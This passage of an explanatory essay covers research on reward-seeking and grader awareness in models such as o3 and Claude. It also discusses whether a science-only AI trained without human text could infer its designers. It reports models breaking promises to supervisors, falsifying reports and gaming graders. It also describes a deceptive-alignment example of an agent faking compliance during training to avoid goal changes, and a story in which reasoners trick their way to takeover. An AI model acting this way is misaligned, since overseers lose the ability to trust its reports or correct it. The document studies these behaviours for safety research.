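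gap = R(G rewards f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G rewards ¬f, D prefers f)

where R is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature. Suppose one copy writes comprehensions in 70% of its answers when the grader rewards them and users prefer loops, and the other writes them in 40% of its answers when the preferences are reversed. The gap is 30 points in the grader's favor. A model that served its users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero.

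To compare gaps across features, they converted each share R to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 48% to 52% are both 4 points, but the first multiplies the odds by 5.2 and the second by 1.2. They also added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every set of answers, because a share of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds.

### Checking the method on known cases

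To test the method on models with known objectives, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favored the party each version was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap for comprehensions was 81 points when the documents set the grader against users.

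On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers point out that the original model already leaned toward the grader and that this version had learned its role least well. Its gaps still moved toward the user compared with the original model's, so the method is better at showing how a model has changed than which party it serves.

A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack, meaning to earn reward on coding tasks without doing them properly. For comprehensions, gpt-oss-120b's average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 points to 15. The larger increase for gpt-oss-120b fits Redwood's separate judgment that it took to reward hacking more strongly. But reward hacking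 isn't the same as reward-seeking. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues note that a model can cheat out of a narrow habit without reasoning about rewards, and that a reward-seeker can behave well.

### The rise during o3's training

The researchers then measured four checkpoints of o3 from the same capabilities training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control they expected to matter little, a fictional European law.

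On average across the tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties stayed about the same. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and in a test about keeping promises, but smaller or uncertain on two other sets of tasks that the researchers examined closely.

The flat gaps between the other parties show that training didn't make o3 more obedient to authorities in general, but o3 might still have become better at learning from the documents. If o3 had always slightly favored the grader but valued the other parties equally, a checkpoint that learned more from the documents would show a larger gap for the grader and no change for the rest. Højmark and colleagues separately examined this explanation and longer reasoning, and concluded that neither accounts for the rise. Their evidence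 comes from a single training run on mostly short tasks.

They also applied the method to honesty. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. In the test, o3 had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
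|---|---|---|
| Broke the promise, if the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Broke the promise, if the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in percentage points | 16 | 78 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| Bits that one attempt gives about which documents the copy had | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The last row shows how well an observer could use whether the model kept its promise to tell the two sets of documents apart, assuming both sets are equally likely. The model's belief about the grader hardly affected its behavior at the early checkpoint, but at the late one, a single attempt gives half a bit of information about that belief. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

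After fine-tuning on the documents that favored finishing the task, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it had before any fine-tuning. It already behaved as though finishing the task was what counted. That could reflect a belief about graders that o3 had learned from its rewards, or just a habit of finishing tasks.

### The tendency and the belief

A reward might teach a model what a particular grader rewards, and it might also make the model more ready to act on such information wherever it comes from. These experiments separate the two effects. The models learned about the grader from 20 million tokens of invented documents, which conveyed one bit about which party wanted what, since each experiment had two possible arrangements of preferences. Reinforcement learning made the models more ready to act on that information.

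Redwood's models are the clearest example of this. Their rewards came from tests that check whether code works, which a comprehension can pass as well as a loop. The rewards therefore gave almost no information about whether a grader prefers comprehensions, yet training on those rewards raised gpt-oss-120b's gap by 53 points. The auditing game showed the same division between what models learn from documents and what training adds.

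Højmark and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning favors reasoning about graders because it is useful under almost any reward. A policy that works out what a task's grader checks, and then provides it, can earn reward on nearly all tasks, while a trick that suits one checker earns reward only on that checker's tasks. Such a general rule can be short, so the rewards need not carry many bits to strengthen it, especially if the model already has the concept of a grader.

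This limits how much we can infer about safety from bit counts. A designer could keep the information in the rewards very low and still produce a model that acts on what it reads about its graders in its pretraining text or in a prompt. The experiments also don't show how much o3 learned about its real graders from its rewards, because the documents described fictional graders.

They also don't show why a model follows its grader. It might value high scores for their own sake, or pursue them to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues' measure gives the same result either way. In the discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter argues that a model with a hidden long-term aim wouldn't reveal it over a trivial hint. The reply is that o3's reasoning is so long and convoluted that nobody can currently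 tell the two motives apart, and that such a small lapse probably wouldn't lead to retraining that removed the hidden aim.

### Awareness that stays unspoken

Searching a model's writing for reasoning about its grader misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Anthropic has therefore looked for grader awareness inside its models and reported the results in system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's tests. It examined unspoken grader awareness in the training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview. Højmark and colleagues report that in Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading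 and the model never wrote about it.

The most detailed account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. Its main tool is a natural language autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal activity at one token into a short description in words. For each coding episode, the researchers picked 50 tokens at random from the model's own text, translated the activity at each, and had a language model check the descriptions for mentions of grading. A Claude model then reviewed the flagged episodes in context and sorted them into two kinds:

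- Passive awareness (the card's word is "nominal"), in which the model merely registers that something will grade its work.
- Exploitative awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret what it does, and acts to satisfy it.

Most of the awareness was passive, and the model almost never wrote about either kind. Anthropic had classified its coding environments by how easily a model could exploit their graders, many of which are language models. Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the more exploitable environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. In those environments, both kinds also increased during training, passive awareness more than exploitative. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also showed an increase, but flagged far fewer episodes. Anthropic analyzed a somewhat different version of the model from the one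 it released.

The researchers then tested whether this awareness affected behavior. They recorded the model's internal activity on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and on longer versions that mentioned training and grading. They used the differences to find directions in the network that represented being graded, then suppressed activity along those directions while the model worked. The model became less likely to label minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct, or announce that it was following the user's instructions. Its reward also fell, most of all when they suppressed the direction that most specifically described exploiting a language-model judge.

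This is better evidence than the fictional documents provide that rewards can teach a model something about what its graders like. Anthropic believes that the graders encouraged these three habits, and the model displayed them more when it represented being graded. But the model learned only a little about its graders. Suppressing its awareness of being graded mostly changed how it presented its work, not how it solved the task, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behavior. The model could have learned some of the link between grading and these habits from human writing, since students make a show of following instructions too.

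Anthropic also found little grader awareness in transcripts of real work inside the company. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness declined only modestly. So other features of the training prompts must also trigger the habits.

### Other explanations

A model's idea of being graded could come entirely from pretraining. People often write about exams, teachers and marking schemes, and researchers write about training AI with rewards. A coding task with explicit pass conditions resembles an exam, so a model that has learned to continue human text might well discuss the examiner. Pretraining probably explains where the concept came from, but it doesn't explain why o3's late checkpoint used it more than the early one, since both had the same pretraining.

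The increase in metagaming could still be a side effect of training that has little to do with the information in the rewards. Talk of graders might spread as Python code did in Shao and colleagues' model, where random rewards strengthened an existing habit. If metagaming rose as much in a second run from the same early checkpoint with random rewards, the information in the rewards wouldn't be the cause. Researchers could also remove text about tests and grading from the pretraining data and see whether the model still came up with the idea of a grader. The result would bear on proposals to train an AI without text about people.

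A model that talks about its grader might instead be rationalizing, choosing an action first and then finding a reason for it. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes o3 as straining to find an interpretation in which a misaligned action is what the developers really wanted. Another LessWrong post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all. There is some evidence for these doubts. In a test about falsifying survey answers, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight and reward, yet its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it began.

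In the promise test, changing o3's beliefs about the grader changed its actions a great deal, so at least some of its behavior depends on those beliefs. Any particular transcript may still be an unreliable guide to why o3 acted as it did. To check one, researchers could delete the passage about the grader, let the model continue from that point many times, and count how often it still chose the same action.

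Detectors can also falsely indicate awareness. Anthropic warns that its natural language autoencoder can invent content, and that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that the model is reasoning about that idea. Sampling many tokens makes false alarms more likely. If the autoencoder wrongly mentioned a grader at one token in 100, and its errors were independent, about 40% of 50-token samples would contain at least one false mention, which is why the second review matters. The 5% figure for Opus 4.8 is also hard to interpret without an error rate, because a monitor with a false alarm rate of one episode in 20 would flag 5% of episodes even if the model had no awareness.

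Anthropic partly guarded against this by also measuring grader awareness with probes, which gave higher readings in the environments and transcripts where the autoencoder had found it. A third tool, sparse autoencoders, failed to find grader awareness. The low rate in real work is also reassuring, but real work differs from training in many ways. In a stronger check, researchers would create pairs of nearly identical episodes, lead the model to believe a grader was present in only one of each pair, and count how often each detector was right.

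Højmark and colleagues' documents may be more persuasive about one party than another, which could bias their measure. One document describes graders as treating comprehensions as a sign of Python expertise. A model that cared only about good code might defer to such a grader but find it odd that OpenAI's leadership had strong views on quotation marks. This could inflate the gap at every checkpoint, but it can't easily explain why the gap grew, since every checkpoint was trained on the same documents. It also doesn't fit the honesty test, since breaking a promise isn't a sign of expertise.

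To find out what the rewards themselves reveal, researchers would need to vary the real grader. They could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that rewards brief code comments and the other with a grader that rewards detailed ones, without describing either grader in words. Each copy would probably pick up the style its grader rewarded, so the style alone wouldn't show that the copy represented a grader. The researchers could then ask each copy to predict its grader's scores for other models' answers, written in styles the copy never uses, and compare these predictions with those of the model before training.

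## A science-only AI trained without text about people

The models in the previous section were all trained on huge amounts of human writing before they received any reward, and they could have learned the idea of a grader from it. Some researchers have proposed training a system without such writing. Its designer would still have to supply tasks and rewards, so whether the proposal works depends on how much these reveal about the designer.

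### Reasons to keep people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for more research on AI designs that work without human models. They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns from expressions of human values, such as approval or observed behavior, or from imitating human thought.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that human modeling makes people's checks of a system's work less independent. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit network, and people test it on invented cities before trusting it with a real one. If the system knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to the testers probably is good, but if it has learned what people approve of, the design may look good only because the system fitted it to their approval. Human modeling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the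 judgment of the people checking them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. Some of the problem remains without human models, because designers who reject bad-looking designs and debug the system are still selecting for designs that fool them, though more weakly.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. A system that mistakenly pursues puzzle solving without limit seems less dangerous than one that has learned human preferences in detail but works against them because of a sign error. A good model of human psychology would also help a faulty system predict which loopholes its overseers will miss. They worry too that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that predicting goal-directed people might produce goal-directed subsystems, although they think modeling people raises this last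 risk only slightly.

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, described a similar plan called STEM AI. Designers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal activity to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. This might be easier than inspecting a chatbot, because the inspector would only have to detect reasoning about people, not judge whether it was helpful or manipulative. Such a system could be very valuable in areas like protein folding, but it couldn't help with research on making AI do what people want.

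Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to specify useful tasks without referring to people, and they warn that "even seemingly 'independent' tasks leak at least a little information" about the human motives behind them. A transit network is for people to use, and even an abstract puzzle contains information about its designer.

### Weight updates and inputs

Information about training could be dangerous in a system that has goals of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* with an agent in a small grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B. It will play five episodes, of which the first two are training. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in both training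 episodes, its goal stays the same, and it can go to B in the remaining three. An agent that knew this would do what training rewards until training ended.

The agent can only use this strategy if it has a goal that extends beyond the current episode, some model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the selection will end. Keeping a system ignorant of people and of its own training is meant to remove the second of these.

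Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a system can get information about its training objective, through weight updates and through its inputs. Training can build into the weights any small piece of information that raises the score, such as a better guess about which tasks are coming, even if the system has no concept of a trainer. Inputs can also be informative. For example, a system that forecasts technology stocks might need data about the AI industry, and could work out its own situation from that data.

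How the system learns about the training objective may affect what it does with the information. If weight updates change its goal to match the objective, it pursues what training rewards. If it only learns as a fact what training rewards, it may keep a different goal and use that knowledge to avoid being changed. Weight updates can also teach it such facts without changing its goal.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest limiting the system's access to information about the objective, but they note that it could still ask why it receives these particular tasks, or why it is so well suited to a certain purpose. They think asking either question might require a much more advanced system.

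The system reads task statements as input, but a reward affects it only through weight updates. If the system first learned to predict technical text, similar statements have also shaped its weights. During reinforcement learning, a policy gradient changes how likely the system's answers are but doesn't train it to predict the task statements. Anything the system could have noticed in one statement is therefore mostly lost by the next episode, unless it affected the answer.

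### What a task statement gives away

A 200-token task statement carries about 600 bits at Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, while a right-or-wrong mark on the answer carries at most one bit. If all 10,000 problem statements in the Llama run had been this long, they would have carried about 6 million bits, compared with about 50,000 for the marks.

Neither figure measures information about the designer. Most of the 600 bits concern the numbers, wording and situation in the problem. Singling out one objective among a thousand takes only 10 bits. A single mark might supply one of them, and a statement about water in a pipe might supply none. The estimate of 3 bits also assumes a reader that already predicts human text well. A system that had never read about people would be much more surprised by the word "patient" but would learn little from it.

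A capable reader could still infer a good deal from ordinary technical problems:

| Feature of the tasks | What it could suggest | How a designer could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Notation, such as base ten and letters from two alphabets | The authors inherited their conventions from several sources | Translate everything into one formal language |
| Units, and quantities that are often near one meter, one second or 290 kelvins | The authors' size, pace and climate | Use ratios without units |
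| Choice of problems, such as many about one virus | Somebody wants to stop that virus, or use it | Mix in decoy problems |
| Order of difficulty | Which steps the authors find hard | Shuffle the problems |
| Errors, such as a missing factor of 2 or two swapped letters | The authors make mistakes and type by hand | Check every problem by computer |

The choice of problems is the hardest information about the designer to hide. If one designer in 20 would ask for molecules that bind to a flu virus, the request gives 4.3 bits about the designer. Mixing in nine decoy topics equally often would leave the system unsure which of the ten mattered, but most of the training would then go to problems nobody needs solved. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a virtual environment generated by a program is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.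 The program would still reflect its author's choices, but there would be far fewer of them.

### The case that a little input is enough

The best-known argument that a powerful reasoner needs very little input is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale, stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second. After about seven weeks, people have received 4,194,304 bits, arranged in a grid. They spend ten years analyzing it before the next grid arrives. From a handful of grids they work out that these are pictures of a world with a different number of dimensions, and derive much of its physics. Much later, the senders start teaching them the word for "rock". People infer that the senders aren't very bright, deduce how they probably evolved, and eventually trick them into granting internet access, then take over in what is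 three days for the senders.

The first grid has as many bits as about 7,000 task statements of 200 tokens, but it was highly repetitive, so it carried less information than that. Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of evidence can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with something reveals nothing about it. But he argues that these limits are much looser than people assume. He claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

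*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by the computational physicist who blogs as titotal, argues that a video of the fall would not be enough. The first frames rule out many possibilities, but later ones are so similar that they add almost nothing. Two apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force about ten billion times weaker than a gentle breeze, so a video can't show that masses attract. Theories with no such attraction are simpler and fit just as well. Titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without simulating gravity.

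This objection is weaker for task statements than for video of a falling apple, which falls the same way whoever is filming. A person chose every word of a task statement, so it is much more closely related to what the system would be trying to infer. The objection is stronger for marks on checkable answers, because almost any designer would give the same marks.

Limited computing power is another obstacle. The people in the story have the best minds on Earth and ten years per grid, and the ideal reasoner has unlimited computation. A trained network gets a few thousand tokens of reasoning per task and needs most of them for the task itself. After about 384,000 episodes, Allchin's agents failed on an automaton that about 90 bits would specify, so real training can fall far short of the theoretical limit.

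A reasoner also needs the idea of a designer before evidence can support it. Yudkowsky's characters knew about minds, evolution and messages, so they immediately suspected that somebody was signaling. An ideal reasoner considers every explanation but gives longer ones less weight. Suppose "someone chose these tasks" takes 50 more bits to describe than "a random process produced them". If the longer explanation predicts each statement better by 0.2 bits, it catches up after 250 statements. A network that doesn't contain the explanation in any form can't compare the two. How much this protects a science-only system depends on which sciences it learns, since textbooks on evolution, control theory or machine learning supply most of the idea.

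Better reasoning makes up for only some of the missing text about people. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) sets out a chain of deductions by which a model could realize that it is being evaluated. Safety evaluations involve increasingly sensitive questions, the current conversation follows that pattern, and companies retrain or withhold systems that fail, so the model could be modified if it fails here. A stronger reasoner is more likely to complete the chain, but the first and third premises are facts about AI companies, which a science-only system would have to infer from its own tasks.

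The story's argument applies least well to rewards. It is about a reasoner that observes each bit, remembers it and revises its beliefs. In policy-gradient training, a reward only makes an answer slightly more or less likely, and nothing in the system has to draw a conclusion from it.

### Piecing together unstated facts

Weight updates can nevertheless give a model knowledge that no single training example contained. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and a city with an invented name, such as "City 50337". City 50337 was located at the center of Paris, but no example said so, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away. Afterwards, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average across five hidden cities, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. They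 could also pick out a food typical of the hidden city.

In a second task, the models saw single tosses of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so a model had to combine many examples. The researchers could identify the right coin from the probabilities that the fine-tuned models gave to each bias in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Putting up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning worked much worse, and failed almost completely for cities and coins, although the models weren't allowed to reason in writing.

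An ideal reasoner would have needed far less training data. Three accurate distances are enough to fix a point on a map, but each hidden city had 5,045 examples. Treutlein and colleagues also describe the ability as unreliable, and conclude that the models of the time were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and today's models are far more capable than either.

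Technical details can also reveal more than they appear to. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. In conversations unrelated to birds, the model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A set of physics problems with old-fashioned terms could similarly reveal when its writers lived.

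Some experiments support Hubinger and colleagues' concern that a system could reason about what kind of thing it is. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarizes work in which researchers fine-tuned models to choose according to a pattern, such as always taking the risky option. Some of the models could then describe themselves as risky. These models could state information they had acquired through weight updates, which weakens the objection that no reasoner observes those updates.

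All these models had ordinary pretraining, so they had learned about Paris, the 19th century and risk before fine-tuning began, and the examples only had to point to the right concept. A science-only system would also have to learn the concept of a designer from the examples, and none of these experiments tests whether it could.

### Filtering the training text

The best evidence on removing knowledge comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The filtered models knew much less about the removed topics, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated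 abilities.

The removed knowledge was also hard to restore. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training on the unwanted material. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of such text. At 3 bits per token, that text carries about 900 million bits, some 170 times the maximum that the marks in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run could have carried. If that much text on the removed subject restored only part of the knowledge, right-or-wrong marks on technical problems are very unlikely to teach a filtered system much detail about people.

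However, the filtered models could use the missing information when it appeared in their prompt, for example through a search tool. An attacker who both fine-tuned a model and put the information in its prompt could defeat every defense that O'Brien and colleagues tried, including filtering combined with later safeguards. A science-only system trained without text about people could likewise use any information about them in a task statement.

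Removing text about people would also be much harder than removing text about a branch of biology. Scientific papers have authors, acknowledgments and funding sources, and a keyword filter for human affairs would delete most existing text. Designers would probably have to rewrite the text rather than select from it. If they used an existing model to do that, the new system might pick up its habits. Scientific American reports that "student" models trained on a "teacher" model's answers to basic tasks picked up unrelated traits, such as a favorite animal, and that filtering the answers may not prevent this. The researchers saw the effect only when student and teacher started from the same underlying model, so a system trained from scratch may not be affected.

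### Whether to worry about the tasks or the rewards

One view is that limiting the information in the reward is pointless while the tasks reveal the designer's objectives. The task statements carry hundreds of times as many bits as the rewards, the system can reason about them directly, and they show what somebody wanted solved. Adding noise to the rewards would slow training and hide almost nothing. In chain-rule terms, this view holds that the information the tasks give about the objectives, I(G; T), is so much larger than what the rewards add once the tasks are known, I(G; R | T), that only the tasks are worth cleaning.

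The opposing view assumes that the designer has already removed clues about their objectives from the training problems. Problems that a program generates in a formal language, without units and in random order, reveal little about who wants them solved. The reward is then the main remaining clue, and the designer can't remove it without giving up control of the training.

Researchers could test these views on small models. A science-only system has no words for its designer, so researchers would have to measure its knowledge through predictions, such as which problem will come next or which of two correct solutions will score higher. With ordinary tasks, both sides would expect the system to keep most of this knowledge even if its marks were assigned by coin flip, but they disagree about cleaned tasks. If content matters most, the system should still predict the designer's choices about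 as well with random marks as with real ones, because the selection of problems reveals those choices. If the reward matters most, its predictions should fall to chance with random marks and change whenever the researchers change the grading rule.

A useful reward always reveals something about the rule that produces it, but that rule may reveal very little about the designer, as when the reward is a mark for correct mathematics. The rule reveals more when the grade depends on human circumstances. Suppose a system is rewarded for designing catalysts, and the reward falls as the price of the materials rises. A platinum design would score lower than an equally effective iron one, and nothing in the chemistry would explain the gap. Over many designs, the system could learn the relative prices of metals, which are facts about a human economy that the designer had kept out of the training text.

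For a system that does useful work, the tasks probably reveal more about what people want than the rewards do, because somebody eventually has to pose the problems they want solved, and the answers are often checkable. Rewards would reveal more if people also graded how the system reasoned, as many safety researchers recommend. Such grades depend on what people find clear, suspicious or acceptable, so they would teach the system about the judgments that Kumar and Garrabrant want it not to model.
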